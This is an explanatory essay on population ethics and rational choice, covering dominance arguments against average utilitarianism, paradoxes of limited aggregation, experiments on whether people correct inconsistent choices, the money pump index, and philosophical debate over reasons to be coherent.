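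A prioritarian can give a better answer by rejecting the ban on plans that lower everyone's expectations. Under the unequal plan, somebody is certain to end up at 16, and we just don't know who. Both expectations rise to 106 only because Ann and Bob share the risk of being that person. Someone who thinks we should care most about how badly off people end up will not be persuaded by those expectations.

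### Average welfare

Dominance is more effective against *average utilitarianism*, because we can state the objection without calculating anyone's expected well-being. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, compare two prospects decided by a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann never exists, Bob 7 |
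| Prospect 2 | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Ann never exists, Bob 1 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 in Prospect 1 and an even chance of 1 or 9 in Prospect 2, so Prospect 2 is better for him. It *stochastically dominates* Prospect 1 for Bob, meaning that his chance of reaching any given level is at least as high, and for some levels it is higher.

But the average utilitarian prefers Prospect 1. Its average welfare is 1 if the coin lands heads and 7 if it lands tails, so the expected average is 4. The averages for Prospect 2 are 5 and 1, so its expected average is 3. Bob's high score counts for less in the state where Ann exists, because it is averaged with hers. The average utilitarian therefore chooses against the interests of the only person the choice affects.

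This takes one choice rather than a sequence. It also avoids the usual replies to older objections. For example, average utilitarianism can favour adding miserable people over adding a larger number of mildly happy ones, but its defenders can reply that no life is worse than nonexistence. That reply doesn't help here, because every number in the table can stand for a good life.

An average utilitarian could instead take each person's expected welfare, given that the person exists, and average those expectations. This gives the right answer about Bob, but Gustafsson and Spears show that it can favour a prospect with lower average welfare however the coin lands. Suppose that in one prospect, Ann and Bob both exist at level 5 on heads, and only Bob exists, at level 1, on tails. In another, only Ann exists, at level 6, on heads, and both exist at level 2 on tails. The second has the higher average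 either way. But Ann's and Bob's expectations are 5 and 3 in the first prospect and 4 and 2 in the second, so this method favours the first.

### From dominance to a sum

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, turn this kind of case into a general argument. They don't assume that people or the moral ranking obey expected utility theory. They rely mainly on two dominance principles:

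- **Social dominance.** If the outcome of one prospect would be at least as good as that of another in every possible state of the world, the first prospect is at least as good. If it is also better in some state, the prospect is better.
- **Individual dominance.** A prospect is better if it stochastically dominates another for someone who is sure to exist and is worse for no one who is sure to exist. Anyone who might not exist must be entirely unaffected.

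The individual principle is weaker than it looks, because it applies only if we can use the same rearrangement of the states of the world to show the improvement for everyone. It doesn't require us to judge whether existing is better for a person than not existing.

To see how this can lead to a sum, suppose Ann and Bob are sure to exist, while Cleo exists only if a fair coin lands heads. We can divide some good between Ann and Bob in two ways, Split 1 and Split 2. Suppose someone thinks Split 1 is better if Cleo exists and Split 2 is better if she doesn't, perhaps because they care how well off Ann and Bob are compared with her.

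1. By social dominance, choosing Split 1 on heads and Split 2 on tails is better than doing the reverse, because it is better however the coin lands.
2. But Ann has an even chance of her two shares under either plan, and so does Bob. Cleo is unaffected. By individual dominance, the plans are equally good.

This is a contradiction, so the comparison between Ann and Bob can't depend on whether Cleo exists. Together with some technical conditions, this independence implies that the value of an outcome is a sum with a separate term for each person. Gustafsson and colleagues then use the two principles to shift benefits between states until the whole difference between two prospects lies in one state. They conclude that prospects rank by their expected sums, without having assumed expected utility theory.

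The resulting formula is more general than total utilitarianism. In each state, every person who exists adds φ(*u*) − φ(*c*), where *u* is the person's welfare and φ is an increasing function. The *critical level* *c* is the welfare at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. We get total utilitarianism if φ leaves welfare unchanged and *c* is the welfare of a life that is neither good nor bad. If φ is the square root, we get a form of ex post prioritarianism. This view satisfies the principles because a coin toss between 196 and 16 doesn't stochastically dominate a certain 100. So the principles rule out the average view but leave open how much priority to give the worse off.

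They also rely on some comparisons involving people who might not exist. The theorem assumes that we can rank any two guaranteed populations, whatever their sizes, and that adding a person at some level is neutral in at least one case. Someone who treats neutrality as a gap in the ranking will reject the first assumption. Gustafsson and colleagues defend it with money pumps and with a worry like Broome's about global warming. The second is the stronger argument against gaps.

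### Fair chances and equal results

Two objections to Harsanyi's argument are easiest to see side by side. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a benefit worth 1:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| Fair draw | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Shared fate | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

The expected total is 1 in each row, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them.

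The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the fair draw is better than favouritism because it gives Bob a chance. But if it doesn't matter which person gets the benefit, the fair draw and favouritism are equally good however the coin lands, and social dominance then implies that they are equally good overall. Greaves lists Diamond among those who doubt that a moral ranking should obey the axioms of expected utility theory, even if a rational person's own preferences should.

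One can reply, as in the case of the mother with one treat, that fairness is part of the outcome, so nobody has to give up an axiom. But this makes Harsanyi's theorem less informative, because if outcomes can include unfairness, a sum of utilities may rank prospects in ways no traditional utilitarian would recognise.

Egalitarians object instead that shared fate is better than the fair draw because nobody ends up worse off than anybody else. Gustafsson and colleagues take the example from the economist Roger Myerson. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 1 or 0 in both rows, so anyone who evaluates prospects only by what each person stands to get must be indifferent. Egalitarians care about how the two people's results are combined, but ex ante Pareto doesn't allow this to affect the ranking. No single axiom in the theorem for changing populations requires indifference here, but together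 the axioms do.

In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Anna Mahtani argues that the ex ante Pareto principle isn't completely defined until we decide how to identify the people it applies to. Suppose a machine has already picked Ann or Bob at random, but nobody knows which. One policy would give 9 to the person picked and nothing to the other, while the alternative would give 4 to each. If we think of them as Ann and Bob, each expects 4.5 from the first policy, so it is better for both. If we think of them as "the person picked" and "the person not picked", the first policy is worse for the person not picked, who gets nothing instead of 4.

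Mahtani considers two ways to complete the principle. The first counts a policy as better for everyone if it is so under *some* way of picking people out. She argues that this is equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. We can always describe people by their places in a random draw, and then each expects the average. She finds it much more promising to require that the policy be better for everyone under *every* way of picking them out. This reading would help prioritarians, because the unequal plan raises everyone's expectations only if we call people Ann and Bob rather than "the one the coin favours" and "the other".

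Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defended ex ante Pareto against this puzzle in 2025. A defender might say we should care about Ann herself, whatever description she satisfies, and that her prospects are better under the policy. But that is a view about what we owe people under uncertainty, and someone can reject it without being inconsistent.

### Small claims beside large ones

Many people would save a million people from paralysis rather than one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from headaches. According to this view, known as *partial* or *limited aggregation*, smaller claims can together outweigh a somewhat larger one, but no number of them can outweigh a vastly larger one.

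Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no view that accepts limited aggregation can be adequate. We think it is fine to cure a stranger's headache even if this carries a minute risk of killing someone else, as when we drive to the pharmacy for aspirin. But if we do this often enough, with a different headache and a different share of the risk each time, we cure a vast number of headaches and are certain to kill one person. Someone who accepts limited aggregation approves of each step but condemns the result.

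Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh one life and 20 fingers outweigh one arm, but that no number of fingers outweighs a life. A rescuer must make three choices between groups of different people:

| | The rescuer saves | The rescuer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
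| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Each choice follows from the view. But over the three days the rescuer saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, and gives up twice as many of each.

The verdicts behind these choices form a cycle, since 20 arms outweigh a life, 400 fingers outweigh 20 arms, and a life outweighs 400 fingers. Wu still defends them. He distinguishes an *immediate* perspective, on which Monday's choice depends only on the people it affects, from a *planning* perspective, on which the rescuer should pick the best result of the whole sequence. Horton's argument relies on both, and Wu thinks someone who believes in limited aggregation should accept one and reject the other.

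Each perspective has a drawback that Horton had already pointed out. On the immediate perspective, the rescuer must save the smaller groups one by one, but would have to save the larger groups if a single choice on Monday decided everything. On the planning perspective, what to do on Monday can depend on whether the rescuer has a weak heart and might not live until Tuesday. Wu replies that each objection gets its force from the other perspective. This is a fair point about the argument, but it doesn't make either result easier to accept.

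Horton's earlier paper, *Always Aggregate* (2018), challenges the same kind of view without using a sequence of choices. Hart illustrates the argument with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. On this view, five people about to lose a limb outweigh one who is dying, and a thousand about to lose a finger outweigh a hundred facing paraplegia. So it seems that the limbs and fingers together should outweigh the death and the paraplegia. But if we pair the groups differently, the dying person outweighs the thousand fingers, and the hundred cases of paraplegia outweigh the five limbs. Huemer's argument about collections of painful lives has the same pattern.

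Hart thinks a defender of limited aggregation can accept this, because claims can affect one another. A football team may lose even though each of its players is better than the opposing player in the same position, and a threatened finger may stop mattering once somebody's life is at stake. But he thinks the arguments do rule out some versions of the view, namely those on which adding a hundred cases of paraplegia to the dying person's side, and only five lost limbs to the other, can turn the decision against the dying person.

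### How far can kindness take us?

In *The Limits of Kindness* (2013), the philosopher Caspar Hare starts from the modest idea that a decent person wants particular other people to be better off, rather than from grand moral principles. He argues that such a person, if rational, is committed to surprising conclusions about conflicts of interest and about which people to create.

A simple case shows how such reasoning can work. Ann, Bob and Cleo are trapped, two in an eastern tunnel and one in a western tunnel, and a rescuer can reach only one tunnel. She doesn't know who is where. Going east gives each person a two-in-three chance of survival, and going west a one-in-three chance. If she wants each of them to live, she should go east for each person's sake.

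Now suppose she learns that Ann is alone in the west. She might see no reason to favour Bob and Cleo over Ann, and be indifferent between the tunnels. But if she would be indifferent whoever was alone, social dominance requires her to be indifferent before she finds out, and she wasn't. So in at least one arrangement she must prefer to save the two. If she treats the three people alike, she should prefer to save the two in every arrangement.

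The argument is incomplete because the rescuer may have a preferential gap between the tunnels. If so, she is in the same position as the collector with the two closed boxes. She can go east when she doesn't know who is where and still think that either rescue is permissible once she knows.

Showing that she must make large sacrifices of her own takes a further argument. In a case of Wu's, a person can suffer one extra second of great pain to spare a hundred others an hour of it. It seems this person should always accept, however much they have already suffered. But about a billion such choices would add up to more than 30 years of pain, and most people think morality can't demand that. A kind person who sees the conflict could accept the decades of pain, refuse some of the seconds, or deny that a series of required choices must add up to a required sacrifice. Each response is consistent,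 and kindness alone doesn't determine which to choose.

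## Do people change their choices when an inconsistency is pointed out?

Some people do, but many don't, and the proportion depends on which rule they broke and how researchers present it. Losing money in repeated trades can also make people more consistent. Outside the laboratory, shoppers' purchases are often inconsistent enough that a trader could in theory exploit them, but there is little evidence that traders do.

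### Savage and his successors

At a conference in Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage a set of lotteries like the ones described earlier. Savage's choices violated his own sure-thing principle, which Buchak rejects. On reflection he changed his answer, and later wrote that he had "corrected an error". His supporters expected others to do the same once someone explained the principle to them.

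In the 1960s, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives decisions designed to make them break rules of consistent choice, discussed the violations with them and let them change their minds. The executives tended to correct violations of transitivity. But people may give way in conversation just because the experimenter seems to know the right answer.

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave people a written argument against whichever choice they had made. Violating the sure-thing principle was still the most common response afterwards. The study had only 29 participants, and no money was at stake.

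Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test online with 147 people and real payoffs:

| First choices | Argument they then read | Number who switched as it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people broke the principle | Savage's, for the principle | 32 (53%) |
| 87 people followed it | Allais's, against the principle | 31 (36%) |

Both arguments persuaded many people, so the total number of violations hardly changed, from 60 to 61. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, which nobody defends. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern. People seem readier to give up a violation when they can't find a reason for it.

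### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which rules they wanted to follow, then tested whether they followed them. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, diagrams of six rules. For each one, participants could let the rule determine a later choice or make that choice themselves. Participants then chose between lotteries that tend to lead people to break these rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

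About 85% of participants accepted any given rule, while only about 10% accepted its opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". But accepting a rule didn't make people any better at following it. This is how they dealt with the conflicts:

| Rule | Violations | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
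| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or changed their choices without removing the conflict. The rule about irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks an option from a list of three to pick it again when one of the others is removed.)

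Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. That fits the figures for transitivity much better than the figures for independence, where people left nearly half of the conflicts unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of this, since people left more conflicts unresolved towards the end.

A follow-up study of 500 people online raises further doubts about independence. When people had accepted independence but made choices that broke it, they changed those choices to fit in 31% of cases, the same rate as when they had accepted its *opposite* and broken that. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. This is only a correlation, but we wouldn't expect it if careful thought led people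 to accept independence.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time in *Reconsidering mistakes*. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only rules for which people were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. They then tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives on 451 Americans online. Participants who had accepted and broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect is modest, and 51% of participants had accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many hadn't understood it.

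Bayle and colleagues suggest that people fail to notice when they break the more complicated rules, which involve mixing lotteries. But people may also understand independence and disagree with it, as Allais did. The result for transitivity is limited too, because in two of the three sets of lotteries that tested it, one option was clearly better than the others, so anyone who chose in a circle had probably not been paying attention. The fact that people correct such slips is weak evidence of what someone like the professor would do, because he has a reason for each preference in his circle.

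### Circles that people stand by

The wish to avoid regret can also give people a reason to choose in a circle. In these three lotteries, a random draw decides which column applies, whichever lottery a person has chosen:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery 2 | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery 3 | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone might choose Lottery 2 over Lottery 1 because they would hate getting €5 when they could have had €14. They might also choose Lottery 3 over Lottery 2 to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and Lottery 1 over Lottery 3 to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. When Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden gave 100 people a version with smaller prizes, 21 chose in this same cycle.

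Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested 237 people in Bonn with lotteries of this kind. They thought Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the standard rules look too attractive by presenting them beside absurd ones. They left out the absurd rules, called the standard ones "choice assistants", and let everyone revise their answers, including people who had rejected a rule or followed it perfectly.

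A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these categories were intentional. The figure was 73% for transitivity and 45% for stochastic dominance, the rule against choosing a dominated lottery.

These results differ from the Ohio results partly because the studies counted different people. When Herweg and colleagues included only people who had accepted the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the share of violations classed as intentional fell to 43% for transitivity and 13% for dominance. Excluding people who reject a rule from the outset makes a larger share of violations look like mistakes. But if they are included, someone who rejected a rule and then clicked through the last stage without thinking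 is counted as breaking it on purpose. In about 70% of the violations classed as intentional, the person had rejected the rule from the start, so the true share of deliberate violations could be lower.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked people about retirement investments in several ways that, according to expected utility theory, should all lead to the same answer. They then showed people where their answers conflicted, without naming any rule. On average, people revised their answers towards consistency. This method avoids pressing people to follow a rule they have just accepted, but telling them that two answers conflict still hints that one of them should change.

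### Does it matter whether people agree?

The economist Itzhak Gilboa thinks we can use these experiments to find out what is rational. On his view, people are irrational if they would want to change their behaviour once someone explained what was wrong with it. If they understand the explanation and carry on as before, their choices are rational for them.

This makes the evidence directly relevant, but it has odd consequences. The same circle of preferences could be rational for one person and irrational for another who is more easily persuaded. Someone who keeps choosing in a circle because they can't follow the explanation may also count as rational.

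The Osnabrück experiment shows why persuasion is a poor test of an argument. Savage's argument led 32 people to start following the sure-thing principle, and Allais's led 31 to stop. If the principle is a requirement of rationality, the second group was right before hearing Allais's argument and wrong afterward, but if it isn't, the first group gave up a reasonable preference for no good reason. We can't tell which of these happened from how many people each argument persuaded.

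The money-pump argument could be sound even if nobody changed their mind on hearing it. But the experiments are useful against the claim that no reasonable person would keep cyclic preferences after thinking about them. They also help distinguish mistakes, which people gladly correct, from preferences that need an argument against them.

### Learning from losses

Perhaps people need to lose money before they see the problem. Psychologists have long known of *preference reversals*, in which people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose a woman prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4 but prefers the safe bet. A trader can sell her the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $4, which leaves her with neither bet and $2 less than she started with.

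Chu and Chu (1990) carried out money-pump trades with people whose prices and choices conflicted. Most stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds. Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals also faded in experiments with competition and feedback. But Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that some kinds of market experience could create new inconsistencies.

People may learn from such losses that they had priced the long shot too high, or they may only learn how to deal with this trader. A professor who has paid the dean three times might refuse to trade again and still have the same cyclic preferences. To find out whether his preferences had changed, we would have to ask him about a choice that didn't involve the dean.

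### Does inconsistency cost much in ordinary life?

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) reviewed the research in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* and found little evidence that people who break rules such as transitivity suffer for it. They concluded that coherence isn't a good general test of rationality. Their finding counts against the idea that inconsistent people are constantly exploited, but it doesn't show that inconsistency is harmless, because small losses spread over many decisions would be hard to detect.

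Competition may be part of the explanation. If one trader could make $60 from the professor's preferences, a rival could offer him the same swaps for $59, and another for $58, until there was almost no profit left. In *Safety in Markets*, David Laibson and Leeat Yariv prove that in their model of a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, even if a monopolist could have exploited them.

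The professor isn't in such a market, because his university has only one dean. Competition would protect his money, but it wouldn't make his preferences more coherent. A lack of successful exploiters also doesn't refute Gustafsson, who never meant his argument as advice about avoiding swindlers.

### Putting a price on inconsistency

Economists can estimate how much a trader could extract from real shoppers, even if nobody is doing it. Suppose a woman buys apples and bread in two different weeks, as in an example from Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*:

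| | Apple price | Bread price | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | $5 | $4 |

Each week she buys the more expensive basket, although she could afford the other one. She seems to prefer the first basket in week 1 and the second in week 2. A trader with the first basket in stock could sell it to her in week 1 for $5 and buy the second for $4. In week 2 the trader could sell her the second basket for $5 and replace the first for $4. The trader would end up with the original stock and a $2 profit.

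The *money pump index*, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, divides this profit by what the shopper spent on the purchases in the circle. Here it is $2 out of $10, or 20%. In general, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the prices at each purchase, and x₁, x₂ and so on the baskets. For a circle in which the shopper could always have afforded the next basket:

Index = Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ

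The dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up, and the basket after the last one is the first.

A shopper's record usually contains many circles, so economists take the average or the median. That is hard to compute, because 25 purchases allow more than a trillion circles of ten purchases. Earlier researchers therefore looked only at circles of up to four purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) shows how to estimate the average over circles of every length. The method puts the purchases in a random order, extracts a manageable set of circles from it and repeats this many times. It gives short circles less weight because this sampling picks them too often.

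Kader applied the method to the grocery purchases of 494 American households and found that 396 had made inconsistent purchases. Their average index was about 6%, or $6 for every $100 spent on the purchases in a circle. The earlier shortcut gives almost the same figure. So inconsistency is common, but the amount at stake is typically small, and to collect it a real trader would have to predict what each household was about to buy.

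The index also treats every conflict as a fault in the shopper's preferences, though some may have other causes. The woman might have had guests in week 2 who don't eat much bread, or she might have been going by out-of-date prices. If she thought each week that the other week's prices applied, she believed she was buying the cheaper basket for $4. Lanier and colleagues show how to recover the preferences of someone who misjudges prices like this. They also prove that, under certain standard assumptions about preferences, the most a trader could extract from a shopper's whole record equals the least that the shopper must have overpaid. The loss is therefore meaningful even if no trader exists, since the woman could have bought the same two baskets for $8 by switching the weeks.

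### Trade-offs between lives

The same test works for moral choices if we replace the price of bread with the number of lives that must be sacrificed to save another. Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues (2022, *PNAS*) asked people to imagine a war in which sacrificing civilians would save soldiers. Participants chose how many civilians to sacrifice, and the researchers varied how many soldiers each sacrifice would save. Many people compromised rather than saving as many civilians or as many soldiers as possible. Their judgements changed with the number of soldiers saved per civilian and largely satisfied the consistency conditions that economists apply to shoppers.

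This is evidence against the view that moral intuitions about such cases are just a set of conflicting reactions. But we can't tell from the test whether anyone struck the right balance. A person who refuses to sacrifice a single civilian, however many soldiers would die, can pass it, and so can a person who counts every life equally. The choices were also all of one type, whereas most of the moral conflicts in earlier sections, such as those about creating people or weighing headaches against deaths, arise between judgements about very different cases.

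Participants in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle about producing the best results, then considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to follow it. Afterwards they endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted for hours. They kept their judgement about the case, whereas people in the Ohio experiment who resolved a conflict usually kept the rule and changed their choice.

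## Can someone who does not mind being incoherent be given a reason to change?

Most people can be given a reason to change, because their incoherence gets in the way of something else they want. But philosophers haven't found a reason for coherence that applies to everyone whatever their aims, and no argument can persuade a person who accepts its premises but won't draw the conclusion.

### Four refusals

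A person who hears that a money pump could exploit their preferences might answer in any of these ways:

- "I will never meet such an exploiter."
- "I will stop trading when I notice."
- "I accept the cost."
- "I trust my judgements about cases more than your principle."

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues with an imaginary friend who gives all but the last of these answers. The friend can't believe that an enormous population of barely happy lizards would be better than utopia, and would rather have intransitive preferences than accept it. When Carlsmith mentions money pumps, the friend says that such cases hardly ever come up. If one did, the friend would choose from the full list of options, plan how to get that choice and stick to the plan. This wouldn't prevent losses from offers nobody could foresee, but the friend guesses roughly how large those losses would be and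 decides they are small enough to accept if the alternative is preferring the lizards to utopia.

Evidence from shoppers suggests that exploiters are rare. Noticing the trap is a less reliable defense, since the victim of the Upfront Money Pump pays at the first offer and has no earlier trades to learn from. The friend's plan deals with this because it is a form of resolute choice. But it also requires a way to choose from the full list, and preferences between pairs don't provide one if they run in a circle.

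Carlsmith thinks that accepting the cost is more reasonable than it sounds. Like the professor who keeps to a plan, anyone with cyclic preferences has to go against one of them to save their money, so coherence is not the free money its defenders often describe. They may care about each of those preferences more than about a dollar. And if they only want more money, practising public speaking might help them more than making their preferences coherent.

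This defence works best for someone whose preferences are about how to act in each choice, and worst for someone who wants a particular result. The professor wanted a job, and after paying $60 he has the one he started with. All he has gained is having followed each preference once. The loss can also be large, since the ruinous version of the Upfront Money Pump costs him more than a million dollars.

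Still, paying to end up where you started isn't always foolish. Carlsmith's friend describes someone who pays to conceive a child who will be moderately happy. This person then hears of an expensive operation that would make the child very happy, feels obliged to pay for it, and does. After that, they learn that the pregnancy hasn't begun, and pay to prevent it because they would rather have no child than a very happy child at that price. They are childless again and poorer, but each decision made sense given what they knew.

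### Staying in World A

The blogger Scott Alexander trusts his judgement about a case more than the principles that conflict with it. In *Book Review* (2022), he discusses *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill, who doesn't think the Repugnant Conclusion is a decisive objection to a moral theory. Alexander derives the Repugnant Conclusion from the mere addition paradox, using his own numbers. World A has five billion people at happiness 100, the highest possible level. World B adds five billion people at 80, and World C has ten billion people at 95. Repeating these two steps leads to a trillion people at 0.01, who barely prefer being alive.

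Alexander admits that every step looks right, but still stays in World A. If he had to give a principle, he would say that creating people with lives below zero is always bad, and that creating people who are happy but below average is neutral or slightly bad. If someone showed that this principle also had terrible implications, he would switch to other principles, or refuse to extend any principle to extreme cases. He knows that this has a drawback, because World B looks so much better than World A.

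Part of this is ordinary good reasoning. If plausible premises lead to a conclusion, and we are more confident that it is false than that the premises are all true, it makes sense to reject a premise. Unusually, Alexander is willing to do this without saying which one. According to Carlsmith, Alexander later wrote that he had been doing philosophy like everyone else, and that he would rather leave this area vague until someone found rules that fit his intuitions better. So a good enough argument could still change his mind.

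The principle he suggests has problems of its own. If adding a happy but below-average person is slightly bad, and the badness adds up, then adding enough such people is worse than adding one person whose whole life is torture. Alexander reports that MacAskill raises a similar objection to the idea that new lives must reach some minimum quality.

His other advice is not to create new people, but the puzzle also arises within one life. Someone could start with a century of bliss, make it slightly better and add many pleasant but duller years. They could then even out the quality, slightly raising the average, and repeat both steps. The result is an immensely long life of barely pleasant moments. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Richard Yetter Chappell points out that we can't be neutral about extra time, as some people are about extra lives, because an early death would then be harmless.

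Chappell was answering other critics of utilitarianism, but his main point applies to Alexander too. If every complete moral view has some unpleasant implication, we can't refute one by pointing to such an implication. A view that leaves out the hard cases only looks better because nobody has yet worked out what it implies.

*Puzzles for Some*, a reply to Chappell, questions whether we need a complete view. Suppose you have a year to live and can exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years and a 0.1% chance of immediate death. Each further ticket multiplies the years by ten and the chance of survival by 0.999. Every ticket seems worth taking, but someone who took 5,000 would almost certainly die at once. The writer would draw balls from an urn, take a ticket for each black ball and stop at the first ball of another colour. No general theory recommends this, but it seems to the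 writer to balance risk and reward well.

Chappell commented that this answers a different question, because it doesn't tell us which gambles are worth taking. Someone choosing only for themselves may not mind. It matters more when the decision affects other people, because being told "I'm happy with my procedure" doesn't help them check whether the decision was good.

### Is the loss the fault or only a sign of it?

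How good these refusals are depends on what is wrong with being open to exploitation. If the problem is the loss itself, people should make their preferences coherent for the same reason they lock their doors, and the strength of that reason depends on how common burglars are and how much the lock costs. Someone who says that exploiters are rare, or that the loss is worth it, is then giving the right kind of answer and may well be correct.

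Alternatively, the loss may only reveal a conflict that was already there. The philosopher David Lewis took this view of Dutch books. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes his remark that a person open to a Dutch book has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". The bettor who would pay $1.02 for two bets can also see that together they pay exactly $1, and holding both valuations would be a mistake even if there were no bookmakers.

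The corresponding mistake for preferences is harder to identify. The professor's three preferences don't contradict one another, since a person can have all of them at once. Carlsmith contrasts this with someone who has decided both to buy a suit and not to buy it. That person can't carry out both decisions, whatever they think of consistency, but the professor can act on all three preferences as long as he only ever has to choose between two jobs at a time.

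### A choice without any trading

In a 2013 paper, Gustafsson tried to identify the professor's mistake by removing the trades. The professor chooses once from all three jobs, and whichever he takes, he prefers another. Looking ahead or keeping to a plan can't help him, because he will get no further offers. Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are defective because they can't guide a person to a choice that will satisfy them. The dean can exploit the professor only because the professor already has this problem. Davidson and his co-authors had made much the same complaint about Mr. S.

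Levy objects that we know from the professor's preferences how he ranks the jobs two at a time, but not how he ranks them when all three are on offer. Gustafsson answered that we needn't know which job the professor would take, because we can suppose that he has to take one. Levy replies that having to choose guarantees the professor's dissatisfaction only if he judges a choice among three jobs by his preferences between two.

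Levy illustrates this with Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then seem cowardly. When he can do any of the three, he may happily go to Rome, which will seem cultured rather than cowardly.

One could reply that when Maurice stays at home, turning down mountaineering is a different option from turning down Rome, so his preferences aren't cyclic. But Broome pointed out that a rule against cyclic preferences would rule nothing out if we could always distinguish options this way. So in some cases, the alternative that a person turned down must make no reasonable difference. Levy thinks that even then the person can avoid dissatisfaction. They might prefer C to A when those are the only options, and still be content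 with A when B is also available.

Levy is right that Gustafsson needs to connect choices between two options with choices among three. But the connection is easy to accept when nothing explains why it would fail. Maurice has an explanation, because the chance to go mountaineering changes how staying at home looks. The professor, however, cares about rank and salary, and adding a third job doesn't change the rank or salary of the other two. A person like the one Levy describes may also still be vulnerable to the Upfront Money Pump, which, as we saw with context-dependent betterness, can exploit people who turn against their favourite option once another is out of reach.

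### Is there a reason to be coherent?

Even if the professor could choose contentedly, we might think his preferences ought to fit together better. Way (2022) explains two kinds of rationality in a review of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together* (2021). People are *structurally* rational when their attitudes fit together in the right way. They are *substantively* rational when they respond correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what their evidence supports.

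The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives examples of ignoring reasons and of being incoherent. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse ignores strong reasons not to, but their attitudes may be coherent. Someone who intends to go to medical school and believes they must take an entrance exam to get in is incoherent if they don't intend to take it. We can tell this without knowing whether medicine would suit them.

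It makes little sense to ask what reason we have to respond to reasons, but we can ask what reason we have to be coherent. Niko Kolodny asked this in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) and doubted that we have one. One difficulty is that such a reason would seem to support terrible aims. Suppose Ava believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. She is incoherent if she doesn't intend to do it. So if she has a reason to be coherent, she seems to have some reason to form that intention, which is absurd.

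The usual answer is that Ava has a reason only to avoid having the belief without the intention, which she can do by giving up the belief. But she can also do it by forming the intention. Joseph Raz argued that if we have a reason to achieve something, we have some reason to take any step that would help achieve it. On his principle, Ava has some reason to form the intention, so the absurd result returns. Other philosophers reject Raz's principle.

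Kolodny also asked what part a reason to be coherent could play in anyone's thinking. We normally believe things because of the evidence, rather than because they match our other beliefs. Similarly, the professor can explain why he prefers one job to another by citing rank or salary, but avoiding a circle in his preferences isn't a fact about either job. Kolodny thought pursuing coherence for its own sake looks like a fetish.

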